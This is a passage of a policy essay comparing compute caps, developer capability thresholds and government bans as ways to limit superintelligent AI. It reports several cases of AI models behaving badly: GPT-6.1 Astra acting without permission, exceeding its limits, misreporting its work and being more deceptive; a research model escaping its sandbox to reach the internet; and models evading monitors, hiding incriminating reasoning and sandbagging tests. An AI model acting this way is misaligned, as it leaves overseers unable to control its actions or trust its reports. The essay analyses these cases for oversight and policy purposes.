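The robot's design also affects how much of its intelligence is checked. In Gemini Robotics 2, the planning model itself can trigger a safe stop. If the law treats this as a safety function, each new version of the planner could need checking, and the check would cover part of the robot's intelligence. A manufacturer can avoid this by having a small separate model trigger the stop instead. That may well be good engineering, since a simple model is easier to test, but it means the most intelligent part of the robot gets the least attention under the machinery rules.

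If the planner is a general-purpose model, its supplier still has duties under a different part of the AI Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The strictest of these duties apply only to the largest models, which the law identifies partly by the computing power used to train them.

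## Limits on the computing power used for training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Developers have made their models more capable largely by increasing training compute, although it does not measure intelligence. A regulator can calculate how much compute a training run will use before the run begins.

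*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI models. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wrote the draft. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it is finished or confidently predict them before training.

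Compute also depends on hardware that officials can find. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border in seconds, but frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, as Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, points out in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Another company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute limit will therefore sometimes forbid a harmless model or permit a dangerous one.

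### How to estimate training compute

Engineers use a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two produce the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameter to improve later predictions.

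Take a large language model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³). The formula gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training the model takes just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for the EU's strictest duties on AI models. Training it on another two trillion tokens would put it over the threshold.

A robot control model is usually much smaller, because it has to send new commands to the motors many times a second. With 7 billion parameters (7 × 10⁹) and a trillion tokens (10¹²), it needs

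6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP,

which is about 240 times below the EU threshold. A compute limit could therefore apply to the model that plans a humanoid's chores and miss the one that moves its arms.

The formula covers a single training run, so a rule must also specify which other computation counts. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would add the large model's training to the small model's total, along with any later fine-tuning. The EU similarly includes the original model's compute in that of a distilled model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A small model inside a robot could therefore have a very high official total.

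### The EU threshold brings duties, not a ban

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act does not forbid training such a model, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

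The Commission can make exceptions to the threshold for models above or below it. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, so a company that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might still face the strictest duties.

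The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The robot control model in the example probably would not count, because it falls below this figure and produces movements.

A robot manufacturer could also adapt someone else's planning model, but it would take on a provider's duties only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute. For the large model in the example, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70 times the compute needed to train the whole robot control model. Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the original supplier, which must tell the manufacturer what the model can and cannot do.

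The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

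So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and independent testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

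These powers are considerable, but they do not limit how intelligent a model may be. A provider may sell a model of any intelligence if it manages the model's risks. Aguirre complains that the Act does not treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and that it could at most keep a superintelligent system off the European market, while a company could still develop one elsewhere.

### How the draft treaty would enforce a cap

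The draft treaty would forbid large training runs altogether. Its authors presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and they stress that its numbers are guesses that need further study. It has three main levels:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
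- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. The main cap is low enough that it would have made illegal both the large model in the example and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The robot control model falls in the middle level. Before training it, the company would have to submit an estimate of the compute and give the technical body access to all its code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The company could use only training techniques from an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and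 order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

This is a lot of supervision for a model that does simple tasks such as picking up cups. It also raises a privacy problem, because a household robot's training data may include video from inside people's homes. Inspectors would not be allowed to take data away, and the technical body would log their access, but householders might still object.

#### Registering the chips

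To enforce the cap, governments would need to know where the chips are. The draft would give each country 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips into a declared facility and register the chips' location, type and quantity. Countries would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and owners could not destroy old ones without supervision.

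Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The drafters calculate that such a cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed, it could train the robot control model in about a month. A small company could therefore break the rule on approvals with unregistered chips, though it would struggle to exceed the main cap.

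Governments could probably find most of the world's AI chips, because a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. The draft's commentary says that 10,000 chips could probably be found too, that it is unclear whether 1,000 could be, and that fewer than 100 would likely be hard to find. The draft sets its limit at 16 chips, well within the range that is hard to detect.

#### Inspecting their use

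Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were doing. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could be useful for running models but not for training them. If inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off.

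A country could request an inspection of a suspicious site in another country. If every member of the treaty's Executive Council consented, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's satellites and intelligence services, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers.

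The same council would control the cap. The head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. If they and the other countries signed, two governments would therefore decide how intelligent the other countries' machines could become.

#### Restricting research

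The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of training across scattered computers. Governments could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such oversight conceivable.

Research on specific applications would remain legal, and the draft treaty encourages "robotics for specific tasks". A robot that only changes hospital beds would qualify, but a humanoid that can learn any household chore is a harder case because its makers want the general ability that the treaty restricts.

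#### Penalties and withdrawal

Each country would set its own penalties for researchers who broke the rules. A country that broke them could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were targeting and stop once the threat had gone. Members would agree not to retaliate, but a nuclear power hit by an air strike might do so anyway, and countries outside the treaty would not have made that promise.

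A member could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it would not escape the cap. Before leaving, it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

### Aguirre's limits on training and running AI

Aguirre proposes a much higher cap on training, 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote. He also proposes capping the speed at which an AI system may run at 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips. This second cap matters because a model can achieve more with the same training if it runs faster or in many copies at once.

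A humanoid's own computer is far below this limit. Nvidia advertises its Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoids and other robots, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at very low numerical precision. Aguirre's cap is about 50,000 times higher. It would affect a robot only by limiting the data centre that does its planning, or if regulators counted many robots as one system, in which case about 50,000 humanoids with this computer would reach the cap together. Aguirre's definition counts every computation that could have influenced an output, so robots that planned jointly might count as one system, but using the same software would not be enough.

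The table shows how the three sets of rules treat the two example models.

| Rules | Large model, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Robot control model, 4.2 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal, with basic duties | Legal, probably with no duties for general-purpose models |
| Draft treaty | Illegal without an exemption | Legal only with US and Chinese approval |
| Aguirre's compute caps | Legal | Legal |

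Aguirre would also sort AI systems below the caps by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he gives robots as an example of strong autonomy. A humanoid with a general planning model would be strong in autonomy and generality, so its developer would have to register it, pass independent audits and convince national authorities that it was safe. If the planner also matched human experts across a broad range of tasks, the developer would need approval before training it. Under these rules, an update that taught a care robot to reason and argue much better could require approval, whereas the EU's machinery rules would probably not require even a new assessment.

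Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips themselves. A chip could stop working after a certain number of operations unless an authority sent it a new licence. Its response time could also show roughly where it is. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a message within a tiny fraction of a second must be close to the sender. Aguirre argues that current chips have the hardware for a first version, and that only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate.

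The treaty's drafters are less optimistic. They think current chips probably have security flaws that owners could exploit, and they cite an estimate that protection able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors on site. Aguirre's approach may be enough to control companies that mostly obey the law, but the drafters' caution seems justified for rival governments.

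### Why a fixed cap becomes looser

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, a fixed cap becomes ten times too loose after

t = log 10 / log k years.

At that point a developer can stay just under the cap and build a model that would have needed ten times as much compute when the cap was set. The treaty's drafters cite a historical rate of progress of about three times a year, and Aguirre cites 2.5 times for image recognition. A rate of six times a year illustrates faster progress.

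| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ten times too loose | A hundred times too loose |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

If the computing power needed to train a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty takes effect would need only 10²² about four years later. Sixteen H100s could then train such a model in a week, without registration or approval. Training efficiency can also improve suddenly. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

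All three systems allow officials to change the thresholds. Aguirre's international agency and the treaty's council could lower their caps, which would be necessary to hold ability constant as training methods improve. The Commission must amend the EU threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. This could mean raising it, since the threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, and a higher figure might do this better as ordinary models grow.

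But if the cap keeps falling, it will eventually cover ordinary computers. The drafters concede that these would become dangerous if the trend continued, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible. This is their main reason for restricting research. Without that restriction, the cap delays the danger by only a few years. Restricting research, though, means governments have to police ideas as well as chips, and ideas are much easier to hide. The drafters admit that a few researchers with common hardware might escape notice while working on a new approach.

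The table may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because researchers often need large training runs to test whether a new method works at scale. A cap would ban those runs and so probably slow progress in efficiency, though nobody knows by how much.

### Better results without more training

Developers can also improve a model after its main training by giving it more time to reason, better software tools or clearer instructions, none of which adds to its training compute. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, varied widely even though they all came from the same trained model, so a cap on training compute would not distinguish between them.

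The draft treaty limits further training of older models, but its definition of training leaves out methods such as better prompting. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had released many of these for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall those copies.

The drafters reply that governments should stop training before dangerous models exist, because controlling how people use them would require more intrusive monitoring. They wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If that is no longer true of late-2026 models, a cap on new training would come too late to be enough by itself. Aguirre's cap on the computing power used to run models would help, but it would still let a developer run an enormous number of calculations.

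### Training in many places at once

A developer could try to evade the chip register by spreading one training run over many small clusters. A hundred secret clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked together perfectly. In practice they would be much slower, because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training and ordinary internet connections can't carry it fast enough.

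The draft treaty is meant to keep this obstacle in place. It counts chips as one cluster if they work together on a task or have very fast connections, even if they are in different buildings. It also limits the memory of unregistered clusters and bans research into training methods that would make scattered clusters more useful. These measures seem adequate against hobbyists, but a government with a secret research programme would be harder to stop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that highly capable AI might help cheats defeat the checks.

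### The cost to harmless uses

Compute is a crude basis for a ban because it measures the number of operations, regardless of their purpose. Training a model that forecasts storms or designs medicines could take more than 10²⁴ FLOP without making it able to deceive anyone. Aguirre argues that his caps are high enough for most useful work, and he expects that "Tool AI would still be an enormous industry" (Keep the Future Human uses the term for AI that remains under human control). But his caps offer weaker protection, since his training cap is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. With efficiency tripling each year, that difference equals about six years of progress.

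The treaty would let people continue to use existing models and would allow exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the technical body considers safe. A maker of care robots could apply for an exemption, but to grant it, officials would have to judge what a large robot model might be able to do besides caring for people. The treaty limits compute because nobody can reliably predict that before training.

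## Limits that developers set by testing abilities

The companies that train frontier models already set some limits based on what a model can do. A company names an ability that could cause great harm, such as breaking into well-protected computers, and describes the level of that ability that would require action, called a capability threshold. Staff then test the model, and if it reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, restricts who may use the model or stops work on it.

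Unlike a compute cap, a test of abilities can distinguish a model that forecasts storms from one that helps people hack, but developers can run it only once the model is at least partly trained.

### From a named danger to a decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, found much the same structure in each. The policies call for tests that draw out a model's full abilities, typically during training, before release and after release. They also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate, and allow the developer to revise the policy later.

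OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of ability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm. At Critical, the safeguards must also work during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, because a model that can break into hardened systems could do damage from inside the laboratory. Neither level bans a model outright, and OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

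Under the framework, OpenAI has tracked dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement comes closest to the fear of superintelligence, because an AI that improves itself might become superintelligent without much human help. None of the tracked abilities is general intelligence, so a model could reason better than every lawyer and doctor without crossing a threshold. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 did not by itself cross one.

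The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. It reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. Google DeepMind also gives such decisions to internal councils. Outside testers have examined OpenAI's models since GPT-4, but OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes their work as a supplement to the company's own evaluations. The developer therefore sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. A company that puts another developer's planning model into a humanoid depends on that decision, and so do the people who live with the robot.

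Some laws now require developers to explain their safety practices. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's and the EU's rules. It noted that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Because the law doesn't require these extra practices, they are presumably the easiest to drop.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

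On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks;
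- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent, including during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) links the company's worries to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra took no part. By then OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

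OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

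The company nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can try again. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

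1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needs its other defences, which include software that screens conversations and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It therefore gave the public a model above the highest threshold, restricting those functions but not the model's general intelligence.

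According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards can also interrupt harmless work. If the monitoring software suspects an unauthorised action, a ChatGPT user may be able to review it, but when another company's product uses Astra through OpenAI's online interface, the task stops. If a humanoid got its plans from Astra this way, they might stop while it was helping someone out of bed, so it would need its own software to finish the movement safely.

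OpenAI also continued this line of development after crossing the threshold. In November it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and writing attacks that use them. OpenAI rates this model Critical too. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla has begun to fix. A complete ban on Critical models would have prevented this defensive work as well as attacks.

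### GPT-6.1 Astra stays in the laboratory

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September because of how the model behaved. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. A Critical rating alone could not have been the reason, since OpenAI had already released a model rated Critical.

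Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. Rai (2026) adds in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. According to Jain, OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model is also more likely to push past a limit.

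This decision is closer to what citizens have asked for than a cap on intelligence. Participants in the European workshops wanted a person to have the final say, and people lose that say when a machine acts without asking or misreports what it did. The same faults would matter in a care robot at any level of intelligence. However, Jain's "bar" is harder for outsiders to check than the Critical cyber threshold, which OpenAI defined in advance and published.

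### The September pause

A separate incident led to OpenAI's second training pause. On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

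During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes.

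OpenAI gave this account on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

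According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a policy document of 18 November, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central control can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires "safety cases" throughout training, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step. The company acknowledges that this slows releases. Developers have to show that a model is safe, instead of following the usual practice of waiting for a test to show that it is dangerous, but OpenAI still decides whether the argument is good enough.

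### Why a clean test result proves little

It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Astra's escape from the browser proved that it could break out, but if it had failed, the reason might have been poor tools or too little time. It is therefore sensible for OpenAI to take precautions when it "cannot rule out" an ability.

Clean results on behaviour have a similar weakness. Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability p each time, and testers see no violation in n independent tests. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

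(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would make about 30 mistakes a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, and neither is certain.

Two tests of Astra gave almost opposite impressions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of them and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute ran other simulations in which both models could plant malicious code in software that other people would install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of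 runs and Sol in 6.3%. In some tests Astra continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

Neither test included OpenAI's normal safeguards. The British figure counts completed attacks, so it may partly reflect Astra's greater skill, and the institute warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Even so, a company that relied only on its own honeypots would have concluded that the problem had gone away. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of break-in OpenAI tested for, but not to respect limits in general.

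Developers also tend to write tests after failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. This is a reasonable way to learn if the first failure is small, but it would be a poor way to find out that a system can overpower the people in charge of it.

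Tests also fail to measure a model's normal behaviour when the model recognises the test and changes how it acts. This recognition is known as evaluation awareness. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarises a December article in which OpenAI acknowledges that more capable models notice signs of an artificial setting and adjust to what they take the developers to expect. Testing can also make a model look worse than it is. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned more about how they were being judged obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

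Deliberate underperformance would be worse, because a threshold applies only to abilities that show up in tests. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer safety rules than Sol. The results show that inspectors might not notice if a later model hid its abilities, though they do not show that Astra does so on its own initiative.

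### The developers' case, and the pressure from rivals

Developers can argue that nobody else knows these systems well enough to set the limits. They see a model months before the public does, watch it work every day and can change a test within weeks. In August OpenAI published its suspicion about Astra and paused some of the work within a day of forming that suspicion. A legislature could hardly have acted so fast. Developers also have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive.

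The argument is a strong case for letting developers run tests, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much risk everyone else should bear. A company can know how often Astra refuses a request without knowing whether strangers should accept the remaining danger. Developers' knowledge also has gaps, since METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

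Competition makes OpenAI's judgement harder to trust, because a developer that stops alone falls behind and loses customers to those that continue. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture puts growth ahead of safety, but no court has yet decided the claim. OpenAI has shown that it will accept some commercial cost for safety. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual conference for software developers, when a new model would have been most welcome. However, its two general pauses in training were short, with one lasting only two weeks and the other 11 days.

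A company can also change its rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it revised its safety policy and dropped its earlier pledge to pause. A company may keep a public promise to avoid shame, but a promise it can withdraw is least reliable in a close race, when people most need it. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, were both calling for the whole industry to slow down.

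### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In an essay that month, Amodei proposed bringing independent evaluators into the laboratories. Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason: outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then a dangerous model may have been running inside the company for months. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a test of the model alone won't reveal that.

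Anthropic went first, giving six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools in October, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. METR can publish without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic may ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms give METR more freedom to publish than it had for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the companies approved which non-public information could appear. Another evaluator at Anthropic, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish.

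On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the evaluators' tasks, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the terms of the agreements. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' announcements support much of the article's factual account.

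| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to an employee's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine the controls on them | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
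| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour during training | "Deep access"; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

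Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the voluntary White House accord that OpenAI had signed, but not Altman's pledge. That seems right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its own work. This term is useful because readers should at least learn what Apollo could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions for its staff.

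Access is also of limited use without time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators who stay for months should do better, though they may also have to rely on the kind of AI system they are checking.

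Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in, and its main power is to publish what it finds.

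## Decisions by governments and by treaty

Unlike METR, a government can order a company to stop and punish it if it continues. As of December 2026, no major government has used that power to forbid superintelligence, although two members of the US Congress have proposed a ban, and the United States and China have begun to discuss the risks.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates its launch to 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence long, with a short introduction that defines superintelligence. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until two conditions are met:

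- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in", meaning public support for building it.

The prohibition is therefore conditional. Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to lift it, because the wording "not lifted before" only rules out lifting it earlier. The sentence leaves open which governments should impose the ban and how they should enforce it.

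People who rarely agree on anything else have signed the call for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the pope on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. By July 2026 the call had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

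The wide range of signatories shows that the worry is shared across political parties. It is weaker evidence of support for any particular law, because the signatories read the sentence differently. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence. A scientific consensus that it was safe would presumably satisfy Russell but might not satisfy Fry.

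### Who could certify the two conditions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change certifies the consensus in climate science. Its scientists review the published research, and governments approve the summary line by line. This works partly because many independent groups can measure the warming. Nobody can yet measure a superintelligence, and a few companies hold much of the evidence about the systems closest to it. The researchers who know these systems best often work for the developers, while some of the most eminent outsiders have signed the Statement. A credible panel on superintelligence would need people from both groups and the kind of access that Anthropic has given METR.

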